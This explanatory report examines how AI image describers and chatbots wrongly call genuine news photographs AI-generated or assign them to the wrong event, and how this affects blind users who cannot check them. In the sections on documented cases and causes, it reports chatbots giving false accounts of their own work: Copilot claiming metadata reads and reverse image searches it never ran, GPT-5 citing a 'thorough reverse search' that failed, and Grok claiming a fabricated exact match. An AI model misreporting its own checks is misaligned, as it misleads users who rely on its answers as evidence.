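# When AI image describers wrongly call real news photographs fake: the effect on blind users and on trust in evidence

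## What is a false alarm about a photograph, and who depends on the describer?

Blind people can now find out what a news photograph shows by giving it to an AI system that describes it in words. Suppose a blind reader finds a photograph of a shelled apartment block in a news feed. The caption names a city and a date, but the publisher has not added alt text, the written description that a screen reader (software that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display) would read out. The reader sends the picture to a description app, which describes broken concrete, a stairwell open to the air and two rescue workers with a stretcher. The reader then asks whether the picture is real, and the app replies that it appears to be AI-generated, although a photographer took it in that street. The reader can't check this answer as a sighted person could, by looking at the picture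 again or comparing it by eye with other pictures of the street, and may scroll on believing that somebody invented the attack.

The scene is made up, but the functions in it exist. Microsoft's *Seeing AI*, a phone app for blind people, accepts pictures from other apps through the share menu and can answer questions about them after giving a fuller description. The mistaken answer is the part that needs evidence, and most of the documented cases come from general chatbots and detection tools, not from apps made for blind people.

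A describer is any AI system that turns an image into words for someone who cannot see it. It can be a dedicated app, a screen-reader feature or a general chatbot. An authenticity flag is an AI system's statement that an image is AI-generated, altered, or from a different place or time than its caption claims. The flag is a false alarm if the image is genuine and its caption is correct.

### How a describer works

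Most current describers run on a multimodal model, a neural network that takes in both images and text. The model typically cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It combines these numbers with a written instruction from the app, the user or both. Then it produces the reply one word fragment at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations.

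Because of that element of chance, the same picture and question can produce different replies, and the wording of the question matters too. In an example from *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), Google's model Gemini said the clothes in an outfit "don't really match" when asked whether they matched, but called them "a fairly standard casual combination" when asked whether they went well together. The paper's examples of outright error include descriptions that reported a family picture in an empty frame, gave a 6 mg dose as 8 mg, and left out a medicine's warning label.

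Unless its maker has connected a separate checking tool, an image describer generates the words "appears to be AI-generated" by the same process as "broken concrete". The user hears both in the same synthetic voice, and nothing marks the first as a guess about the picture's origin.

These describers are now part of ordinary phones and computers. The dedicated app Be My Eyes says it has more than half a million blind users worldwide, and its Be My AI function describes pictures and answers questions about them. In May, Apple (2026) announced that the iPhone's screen reader, VoiceOver, would gain an Image Explorer with detailed descriptions of photographs anywhere in the system. Apple's *Accessibility Features* page now also lists it for the Mac. Android's screen reader, TalkBack, has worked in two stages since 2024. According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), a small model on the phone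 described images automatically, and a larger one on Google's servers gave more detail on request. Google's *What's new with TalkBack 16.0* adds an "Ask Gemini" button for follow-up questions. Microsoft extended AI descriptions, through its assistant Copilot, to all Windows 11 devices in March 2026, according to its *Complete guide to Narrator*.

Blind and low-vision people also use general chatbots. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of how they handle private visual information, reflects this habit in its title. The distinction between chatbots and accessibility tools is also becoming less clear. In December 2025 a developer, mahmood (2025), in *[New Add-on] Vision Assistant Pro*, released an extension that puts Gemini inside NVDA, a screen reader for Windows.

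Dedicated apps often rent their model from the same companies that run the chatbots, and they inherit its behavior. Be My AI ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 during testing. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) told users that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them undescribed for privacy reasons, and acknowledged that blind users found this frustrating. OpenAI's rule had changed what blind users could learn from a picture. Evidence about a chatbot therefore has some bearing on an app that uses the same model, but it does not transfer directly, because the app's maker adds its own instructions and may use a different version.

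### What a flag can assert

When a describer calls a picture AI-generated, it implies that no camera recorded the scene. "Altered" is a weaker and more ambiguous word. Picture editors routinely crop photographs and adjust their brightness, so a describer can correctly say that an image was edited and still make a listener think of forgery. A record of which tool someone used, and for what, can distinguish a crop from an inserted explosion, but a one-sentence answer may leave it out.

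The remaining kind of flag is misattribution, which assigns a genuine image to the wrong place, date or event. Suppose the describer identifies the shelled apartment block as a building in another country, photographed in an earlier war. The real caption now looks false, and the reader no longer accepts the photograph as evidence that this attack happened in this city on this day, just as if the describer had called it AI-generated. Misattribution may even be more persuasive, since people do pass off old war pictures as new ones and a specific place name makes the description sound well informed. A tool that looks for traces of AI generation wouldn't help, because it could correctly find none and the reader would still reject the caption.

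Many wrong descriptions don't call the photograph fake. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a picture of three people in suits at a funeral, captioned as people smiling at a party. An error like that can clash with the headline and make a reader suspicious of the story, but it should be counted separately from false alarms because the system has made no statement about authenticity.

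Crossing the true state of the image with the describer's output gives four outcomes.

| | Describer gives an authenticity flag | Describer gives no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine image, correct caption** | False alarm | Correct pass |
| **Generated, altered or miscaptioned image** | Caught fake | Missed fake |

The right-hand column needs care because a blind user may take a plain description as a sign that nothing is wrong, even if the describer never checked the picture. A sighted person who gets the same description knows that nobody has checked. A describer that never mentions authenticity will flag no genuine photographs but miss every fake, while one that calls everything fake will catch every fake but flag every genuine photograph. Testers therefore need to measure separately the share of genuine images that a system flags and the share of fakes that it fails to flag.

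The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common. A false alarm could increase that advantage, because a person who denies a real attack can quote the AI's answer as if it came from a neutral expert.

### How a flag reaches the user

A describer may raise a false alarm while describing a picture for a user who expressed no doubt about it and wanted the description for another reason.

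It is probably more common for the user to ask, and Google encourages this. Since November 2025, people have been able to upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether AI made it. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reports 50 million uses by May 2026, when the company extended the function to its search engine and announced it for the Chrome browser. Gemini looks for a hidden signal in the picture and will also "use its own reasoning", as Kohli and Richardson (2025) explain in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. A genuine photograph that no AI tool has touched should contain no such signal. Unless the file carries some other record of its origin, anything the answer adds about whether the picture looks artificial then rests on the model's reasoning, and a listener may be unable to tell that this part is a guess rather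 than a measurement.

The third route is a marker that someone else has attached to the image or the post, which the describer or screen reader passes on. Three technologies stand behind most such markers, and they support different conclusions:

- A detector estimates from the pixels how likely it is that an image is AI-generated. It looks for statistical traces that image generators leave behind, so it can give a result for any picture, including one from an ordinary camera.
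- A watermark, in the sense that matters here, is a hidden signal that an AI tool puts into the images it makes or edits. Google's version is SynthID. Finding it is strong evidence that a particular company's tool was involved, while its absence leaves the question open.
- Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how people have edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity; C2PA (2025) defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content".

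Of these, only provenance data can provide direct evidence that a photograph is genuine, because some cameras, including the one in Google's Pixel 10 phone, sign a picture as they take it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that an upload, a change of format or a screenshot can easily remove this data, and that a watermark is more likely to survive. The company's checking tool covers only content from OpenAI's products, and when it finds no signal, it gives no firm conclusion about whether those products made the image. A blind reader who asks a chatbot for a yes or no may get a less careful answer.

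These markers often fail to reach blind users. Ide, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Signals of Provenance*, interviewed 15 sighted and 13 blind or low-vision people and watched them explore AI-made posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Eight of the sighted participants noticed visible marks on the content, and five noticed the platforms' one-line AI labels. None of the blind or low-vision participants noticed either, though five of the 13 picked up the information from titles. On one Instagram post, the alt text described an influencer standing against a black pillar in a subway station but left out that the image came from AI. The sample is small, and most participants used laptops, where some of the labels behave differently than on phones, but it is hard to explain by chance alone why no blind or low-vision participant noticed the marks or the labels.

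Those posts really were AI-made, so the immediate harm was a missed fake. The same barrier also blocks false alarms, since a screen reader that skips a correct label will skip a wrong one too. This accidental protection will probably shrink, because more labels will reach blind users, including mistaken ones. The EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), and the law firm Philip Lee notes that the accompanying voluntary code asks for labels that comply with European accessibility law. TikTok already applies some labels automatically, and Ide and colleagues report that under its policy a label is permanent once applied.

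### Whether description apps raise the subject themselves

No maker of a description app or screen reader appears to document whether its describer comments on an image's authenticity without being asked. Apple warns users not to rely on VoiceOver's descriptions in high-risk situations, for navigation or for medical diagnosis, but does not mention fake images. In *Frequently asked questions about rich image descriptions*, Microsoft says that Narrator's descriptions may be inaccurate. It advises against using them for images that contain maps, flags or globes, which would rule out many war photographs, because a misreading could spread misinformation. Microsoft does not say whether Narrator might call a picture fake.

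Google makes both a describer for blind people and a tool for checking images. It names the Gemini app, several search features and Chrome as places where the check works or soon will. It does not list TalkBack, its screen reader, so it is unclear whether TalkBack's "Ask Gemini" feature looks for a watermark or answers from the model's reasoning alone.

The developers of NVDA came closest to building doubt into the output. Their experimental describer, which runs on the user's own computer, invented details, especially when describing material other than photographs. NVDA's *Add warnings to AI image descriptions* records that the developers put "Could be" in front of every description and warned people not to use the feature in high-stakes situations. The warning concerned what a picture contains, not whether it was genuine. By February 2026 the developers had withdrawn the feature from the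 test version over quality problems, according to a reply to Shah (2026) in *Status of AI-powered image description feature*.

This omission is weak evidence either way. A general model can remark on a photograph's authenticity even if the app's maker didn't plan for it, and an instruction that users never see could suppress such remarks. Only tests of the apps themselves would show whether they make them.

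### Who depends on the answer

Blind and low-vision users who cannot see an image well enough to check a description of it are the most exposed to false alarms. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling tools for blind makers, reports from a review of earlier research that blind users cannot independently confirm what an AI tells them about visual content, and that some treat the AI as more authoritative than it is.

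Other evidence suggests that blind users are quite sceptical of descriptions. In a two-week diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 blind and low-vision people rated their trust in each description they received. The average was 2.43 on a four-point scale, between "a little" and "somewhat". The app used an older kind of model that did not answer follow-up questions, and today's longer, more fluent replies may earn more trust, whether or not they deserve it. One blind participant in the interviews by Ide and colleagues distrusted automatic alt text after Facebook described a photograph of a dog in someone's lap as a child and a cat.

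That participant knew about the dog. The people in the diary study were also photographing their own surroundings, where a user can often touch the object or ask someone in the room. Chen and colleagues point out that the other senses help mainly in such real-world settings. A user who doubts the description of a photograph of a street in a distant war can check it only against other people's words, starting with the caption that the describer has just called into question.

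## How often have AI systems called genuine news photographs fake?

Most of the documented mistakes happened on the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether a picture is real. Grok's replies are public, so fact-checkers can compare them with the picture's origin. Conversations in a description app are private, so the same mistake there would leave no public trace. The published cases don't record whether any of the people who asked were blind.

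### Cases that fact-checkers resolved

On 8 March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. When a user of X asked Grok whether a photograph of the scene was real, Grok answered more than once that it was AI-generated. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact established that the photograph was genuine by tracing the view to a street near the station and matching details with other images and reports of the fire (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026).

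Grok made the opposite mistake about a video of the same fire. It endorsed a Turkish-language account's caption that placed the video in Tel Aviv. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reports in *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* that a later reply described the video as a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv. Grok eventually produced an apology for misidentifying the video. Full Fact mentions no correction about the photograph.

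The best-known errors, about hungry children in Gaza, were misattributions. On 26 July 2025 Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press (AP) photographed a girl pleading for food in a crowd in Gaza City, and newspapers around the world ran the picture on their front pages. Grok told users that she was a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) quotes one reply that dated the picture to 10 August. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) includes another that dated it to 11 August and credited Rodi Said, a Reuters photographer.

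The agency's files show that Hana's picture belongs to a set of 11 from a community kitchen. Another picture in the set shows the same girl from a different angle, and the metadata gives the time and place. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, and Dirga found one picture of a girl of similar age and features, but none that matched. Grok had linked a genuine photograph to a real photographer and a real event, so anyone who looked them up would have found that both existed.

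After other users objected, Grok corrected itself in the early hours of 28 July, crediting Hana and giving the right city and date. The next morning, another reply again described the girl as a Yazidi in Iraq.

The same thing happened again within a week. On 2 August, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, severely underweight, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Grok said the girl was Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in October 2018. AFP knew who had taken the picture and when, and its reporters spoke to the mother. In *Grok, is that Gaza?*, Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) report that Grok acknowledged the error when challenged but repeated it when asked again the next day. They also tried Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral that is trained partly on AFP's articles, and it too placed the girl in Yemen.

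A third set of cases comes from the Iran war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. When users asked Grok about a video of the damaged building, it first said the video showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. It told other users that the video showed a 2021 attack in Kabul, and told others, correctly, that it came from Minab. Grok gave all three answers within about a day, according to *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026). When one user asked for proof of the Peshawar version, Grok linked to an old news broadcast whose footage looked nothing like the video, then claimed an exact match down to a silver car. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building to coordinates in Minab, and the BBC verified clips from the scene.

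Grok also said that a still image of the destruction was old, and users cited that answer to accuse the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* quotes RTVE's fact-checkers as saying that Grok kept giving this answer for hours and called the media reports a hoax. Grok eventually corrected its claim that a video from the Spanish news agency EFE was old footage from Kabul, but the correction did not go viral as the error had, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026).

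Days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves dug for the children. In this case people, rather than an AI system, called the photograph AI-generated. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora did so immediately, and that later verification confirmed the photograph was authentic. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) reports that Grok wrongly located the graves in Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave other users a different, contradictory explanation.

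Grok also stuck to a wrong answer about a genuine video from Tehran, which showed fire running along a boulevard's drainage canals after Israeli strikes. It identified the scene as a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users supplied footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and X's head of product told the chatbot to revise its answer, but RTÉ quotes it as replying, "Real events yes, this video no."

Among these cases, only the Glasgow photograph was judged to be AI-generated. In the others, Grok gave a genuine picture the wrong place and date. Such errors were serious and sometimes recurred after a correction, but the cases can't show how common they are, because fact-checkers write about wrong answers that many people repeated. RTÉ counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok on the first day of the Iran war, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. Many of those mentions had nothing to do with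 pictures, and nobody knows how many genuine pictures Grok judged correctly.

### Ten agency photographs and seven chatbots

To measure a false-alarm rate, testers have to give a system pictures they know are genuine and count how many it calls fake. Several groups have done this or something close to it, but they tested general chatbots and detectors. None of them used a description app or had blind people ask the questions.

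In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the best-known test of how well chatbots verify news photographs, described in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. The researchers gave seven chatbots, counting two versions of ChatGPT separately, ten pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies, all showing news events that often attract misinformation. They asked whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could find those details fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online.

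Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) had the location, date and photographer all correct. The other 95% were not all false alarms, because an answer could correctly call the picture real and still fail this standard by naming the wrong photographer.

The figures on false alarms are less complete. Each of the seven chatbots called at least one of the ten photographs AI-generated. The worst, o4-mini-high, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had promoted for its visual reasoning, did so for six. That makes at least 12 of the 70 pairings of a chatbot with a photograph, or 17%, and the share is higher if any of the other six chatbots misjudged more than one photograph. The 280 answers work out to four per pairing, and a pairing counts here even if only one of its answers was wrong.

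Some chatbots also sometimes labelled one version of a photograph AI-generated and the other real when given both the downloaded file and a screenshot. A blind person who sends an image describer a screenshot of a post might therefore get a different answer than a friend who sends the saved picture.

The AI systems in the test also misidentified the place or event in some photographs, errors that a count of "AI-generated" verdicts leaves out. Grok placed a flood in Valencia in Venice, Italy. o4-mini-high mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one wrecked by shelling in Ukraine. Microsoft's Copilot said a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake showed a cathedral in Moscow.

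GPT-5, the newest model tested, was the best at tracing pictures, getting all three details right just over a quarter of the time. It still called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated. The test used models from summer 2025, which the companies have since replaced.

### Fifteen war photographs and five detectors

In April and May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five AI image detectors on 15 authentic images of the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the AP, *The New York Times* and Google Earth (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It used the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted any score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

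The detectors called genuine news photographs fake in 10 of 75 checks, or 13.3%. ScamAI produced six of the ten false alarms, while two other tools produced none.

Blachez and colleagues then had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok edit the same pictures in two ways. For the light edit, they asked for better lighting and a blurred background. The heavy edit changed what the picture showed, for example by adding a missile strike on a ship or smoke over a nuclear facility.

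| Detector | Unedited photographs flagged | Lightly edited versions flagged | Heavily edited versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | figures conflict |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The counts for the light edits follow from the article's percentages. The article gives Hive's result on the heavy edits as both nine of 15 and 73.33%, which would be 11 of 15, so neither number is safe to use.

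A detector can avoid flagging genuine photographs and still miss many fakes. Sightengine flagged no unedited pictures, but it also failed to flag ten of the 15 that the testers had altered to tell a false story. Its founder told NewsGuard that the basic model is meant for images that are fully generated or heavily edited, and that the company sells more sensitive models. AI or Not raised only one false alarm and caught every heavily edited picture.

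The middle column is harder to judge because an AI tool had altered those pictures, but the scenes and people in them were real. A detector that reported traces of AI editing would be right, and ScamAI's co-founder defended his company's results that way. Three of the five tools flagged at least 12 of the 15 lightly edited pictures, about as often as they flagged the heavily edited ones. The chance of a misleading flag could therefore be far higher than 13.3% for a news photograph that someone has brightened with an AI tool before posting it.

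Consulting a second detector would not have helped much, because at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, counting all three versions.

### What fifteen photographs can show

Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes on the 15 unedited pictures, but that is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine war photograph in ten would still have about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of getting all 15 right, assuming its errors are independent.

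Statisticians often rule out a rate if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. An error rate of about 18% would produce 15 passes in a row about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the perfect scores are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost one in five. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of error-free trials, gives 20%.

Outside the test, Hive had rated a genuine video of Israel's prime minister in a café 96.9% likely to be AI-generated.

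The bad scores are uncertain too. ScamAI raised six false alarms in 15, so the standard 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 16% to 68%. For ZeroGPT, with three, it runs from about 4% to 48%. For o4-mini-high, the Tow Center's result of six photographs in ten has an interval from about 26% to 88%. Even these ranges assume that the testers drew the pictures at random from the ones people ask about, which they didn't.

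The sample is small but still supports some comparisons between tools. ScamAI and Hive were tested on the same 15 photographs and disagreed on six, all of which ScamAI wrongly called fake. If the two tools were equally error-prone, six disagreements would all fall on the same side in only one test in 32, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. ZeroGPT and Hive disagreed on three photographs. Three disagreements would all fall on the same side by chance in one test in four, so NewsGuard's result is not enough to rank those two.

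The overall 13.3% is an average across five tools that NewsGuard chose, so it does not measure any one person's risk. A different five would have produced a different figure. The 75 checks also provide less information than checks of 75 separate photographs would, because one unusual picture can mislead several tools at once.

A test would need to be much larger to show that a system rarely calls genuine photographs fake. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the system would have to describe 59 genuine photographs without calling any of them fake. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would have to do so with about 300.

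### Why a list of debunked claims gives no rate

In August 2026 Full Fact published a larger set of chatbot errors, which at first sight suggests that false alarms are rare. Since February, its reporters had written a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, once shortly before publishing the fact-check and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

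Only two of the 39 entries concern genuine footage that a chatbot called AI-generated, and both are about the same clip of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled it AI-generated both before and after Full Fact published its article. The clip had been circulating with a false caption, so a user who rejected the post because of Gemini's answer would have been right to reject it, but for the wrong reason.

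By contrast, in 17 entries a chatbot judged an AI-generated or otherwise faked picture or video to be real. In one of these, both Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral.

These numbers don't show that chatbots miss fakes far more often than they flag genuine pictures. Only genuine, correctly captioned images can produce false alarms, and the sample probably held few of them, because Full Fact's reporters asked about claims they were already checking, most of which turn out to be false. If, for illustration, they had asked about 200 pictures, of which ten were genuine and correctly captioned, a chatbot that was wrong about a fifth of each group would have produced two false alarms and 38 missed fakes.

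The published list also gives the number of errors but not the number of questions, so readers can't calculate a rate for missed fakes either. Full Fact wanted to see how chatbots handle misinformation and whether its articles improve their answers, and the method makes sense for that purpose.

Both companies that replied objected to how Full Fact had accessed the models. OpenAI pointed out that the charity had used an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call a model, rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the image files. The second objection is serious because a model given only a link may never process the picture, and its answer is then weak evidence of how it judges photographs.

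Google's spokesperson said that the study used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but the newest was the one that mislabelled the market fire. Google also ran its check after Full Fact contacted it, when the charity's corrections were already online for Gemini to find. X did not reply.

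The complaint that Full Fact used the API matters less for blind users, because a description app that uses a model from OpenAI or Google normally reaches it through the API too. In that respect, Full Fact's method was closer to how such an app works than a test of the ChatGPT website would have been.

### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have published how often models released since mid-2026 wrongly call real news photographs fake. Three studies come close, and all of them use far more pictures than the Tow Center or NewsGuard did.

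*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 66 real photographs of faces and 132 AI-made versions of the same faces. Each model saw four labelled examples, then had to answer "real" or "AI" for one picture at a time. Of two models released that July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol called one real photograph AI (about 1.5%), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI-made portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. Claude Opus 4.8, tested in June, called 68% of the real photographs AI.

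In an earlier study with the same pictures, 1,667 adults also called about 14% of the real portraits AI. The best new model made this mistake much less often than the average sighted person. Claude Fable 5 was better than people at telling real pictures from AI-generated ones, but it made the mistake more often because it needed less evidence to answer "AI".

These figures are uncertain. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with other labelled examples, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the pictures, partly because answers vary between runs. Claude Fable 5 changed its answer on the fewest pictures, 11.4%, and its 22.7% figure came from the worst of its six runs. The companies may also have trained their models on the public collection that supplied the portraits, which would tend to improve the results. A clean portrait is also easier to judge than a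 compressed photograph of smoke and rubble.

*SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of real images, at 450, but they are mainly notices, receipts, certificates, charts and screenshots. Asked whether each image was AI-generated, 15 multimodal models wrongly flagged 17.1% on average. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79.6% for a small open model from Meta. GPT-5.4 flagged 2.4% and Grok 4.3 15.3%.

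The study included three of the detectors in NewsGuard's test. Hive flagged 0.9% of the real images, Sightengine 5.6% and AI or Not 6.7%. Hive's rate is about four errors in 450 images, which is much firmer evidence than no errors in 15. But the images were documents and screenshots, so the result may not hold for war photographs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely called real images fake, but it also recognised only 12.7% of the AI-made documents in the same test. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 69.5% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of the real images, so catching more fakes doesn't have to bring an equal rise in false alarms.

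The wording of the task may matter as much as the choice of model. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether the situation in a picture had factual support, without giving them a caption. Judging from the picture alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 71% of the 377 images whose content was supported. GPT-5.5 rejected about 20%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from August 2026, rejected 28%, but only 16% when it could search the web and compare the picture with others. Searching made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

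Some of the supported images were AI-made pictures of events that really happened, so these rejections are not strictly a false-alarm rate. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never called a real document AI-generated, yet it rejected most pictures of true situations when the question was about facts. The two tests used different images, so the wording of the question can't explain the whole gap. But a blind user who asks "Is this real?" could be asking whether the image is AI-generated or whether what it shows is true, and the model's answer may address the wrong question.

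### Faults in Google's watermark check

In July 2026 Maarten Schenk, of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that Google's Gemini could also report a hidden watermark in a photograph that had none. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes four chats in which he uploaded a genuine photograph or video and an AI-made one, in different orders, and asked whether each file carried Google's SynthID watermark. In all four chats, Gemini gave the same result for the second file as for the first.

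Schenk's colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. A genuine photograph was wrongly flagged as AI-made if the first picture in the chat came from Google's AI, and a fake went unflagged if the first picture was genuine. A blind user of a chatbot could easily check several pictures from a news feed in one conversation, and would have had no warning of this. On 16 July Google told Schenk that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and his tests appeared to confirm it.

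In October Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had also applied the label "made or edited" with AI to five images that politicians had shared, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real" in its headline, which is a sensible qualification because someone who posts a picture may not know that another person had already edited it with AI.

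## Why do AI systems mistake real photographs for fakes?

The mistakes an image describer can make depend on its components. A describer without web search can't draw a conclusion from an empty search result, and one without a detector can't pass on a detector's error. But any describer that runs on a multimodal model can judge a picture by its look, or match it from memory to the wrong event. Makers of description apps seem to publish little about whether their apps search the web or consult a detector, so the evidence from chatbots and detection tools can't show which of these mistakes a particular app is likely to make.

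### Searching for words instead of the picture

A reverse image search computes a kind of fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes and textures, then looks for stored pictures with a matching fingerprint. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test instead described the picture in words, turned the words into search queries and refined the queries until they had an answer, according to CJR, the journal that published the test.

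Chatbots can sometimes trace a photograph from the visual clues in it. When the testers gave Perplexity a photograph of a flooded street in Valencia, it identified a Spanish-looking number plate, stucco walls and muddy brown water, then searched for and found the correct flood, date and photographer. This was the only one of the ten photographs it traced correctly. Grok also identified the plate and the buildings, but it took the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt as a clue to the location. Because the other clues pointed to Europe, it concluded that the photograph showed Venice, Italy.

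OpenAI's o4-mini-high misidentified a photograph of a Moroccan kitchen in a similar way. Sergey Ponomarev took the picture for *The New York Times* in a wrecked house in Azgour after the earthquake of September 2023, but the model dated it to the early weeks of the war in Ukraine. A phrase such as "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both his picture and an Associated Press photograph of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine. According to CJR, the mix-up happened because the model reduced the picture to a phrase that left out whatever distinguished the two rooms. A sighted reader could compare the photographs, but a blind reader with the correct Moroccan caption would hear only that the caption was wrong.

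A reverse image search that finds nothing can do as much damage as one that finds the wrong thing. GPT-5 labelled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated. Its stated reasons were that a "thorough reverse search" had not found the picture and that such a scene, if real, "would likely appear in press coverage of war or disaster". The second reason was reasonable, and the press had published the photograph, but the search had failed. GPT-5 appeared to run real reverse image searches only occasionally, and other chatbots in the test often defended false alarms with the same incorrect claim that no news outlet had used the picture.

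How much an empty search should count depends on how often the search finds pictures that are genuine. GPT-5 fully traced about a quarter of the agency photographs. Take 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake, and suppose that a search never finds a source for a fake but finds one for a quarter of the genuine pictures. It comes up empty for all 100 fakes and for 675 of the 900 genuine pictures. Of those 775 pictures without a match, about 13% are fake, barely more than the 10% at the start. If a better search found 95% of the genuine pictures, only 45 of them would lack a match, and an empty result would mean a 69% chance of a fake. (GPT-5's quarter counts only answers with the place, date and photographer all correct, so its searches may have found somewhat more than that.)

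In the first hours after an attack, an empty result from even a very good search is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Search engines have not yet indexed most of the news pages, and a resident's phone picture may exist in a single post. If 10% of pictures were fake and a search could find only one in 50 of the genuine ones, 10.2% of the pictures with no results would be fake. The agency photographs in the Tow Center's test were easier to find because news outlets had already published them widely.

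Even finding an exact copy of a photograph online can mislead an AI system, because the copy comes with whatever people wrote when they posted it. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes four cases in which Google's AI summaries of image-search results repeated false claims that the charity had debunked. A Google spokesperson said the errors arose because the visual search found web pages and posts that paired a matching image with false information, which the summaries then used. In those cases the summaries made false captions look true, but they could also call a genuine photograph fake if enough people had posted it with that claim.

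Reading visual clues is still useful, especially when no copy of a picture exists online. CJR cites a test by the investigative group Bellingcat in which three ChatGPT models were better than Google Lens at working out where pictures were taken. In the Tow Center's test, most of the chatbots could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact spot. A trained fact-checker can treat such clues as leads to verify, but the chatbots tended to present them as findings.

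They also gave unreliable accounts of how they reached their findings. Copilot, which placed a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake at a cathedral in Moscow, claimed to have read the metadata of a screenshot that had none, run three reverse image searches, used a Bellingcat tool that analyses shadows, and searched US copyright records. It credited the photograph to a "John Smith". Such a list of checks could easily persuade someone who cannot see the picture.

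### Judging from the pixels

Developers train a detector on many images labeled "real" or "AI-generated", and it learns which pixel patterns tend to go with each label. It then scores a new image without searching for the picture elsewhere, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. A score of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the picture is fake.

News sites shrink photographs and social networks compress them, and both steps discard some of the fine grain left by the camera sensor. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing and compression can lead its detector to flag a real image as fake. He said unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can do the same because AI-made pictures often have them too, and that news pictures from war zones can have several of these qualities at once. Smoke probably adds to the problem, since it covers detailed surfaces with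 a soft gradient. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real picture, and the head of AI or Not also mentioned low image quality.

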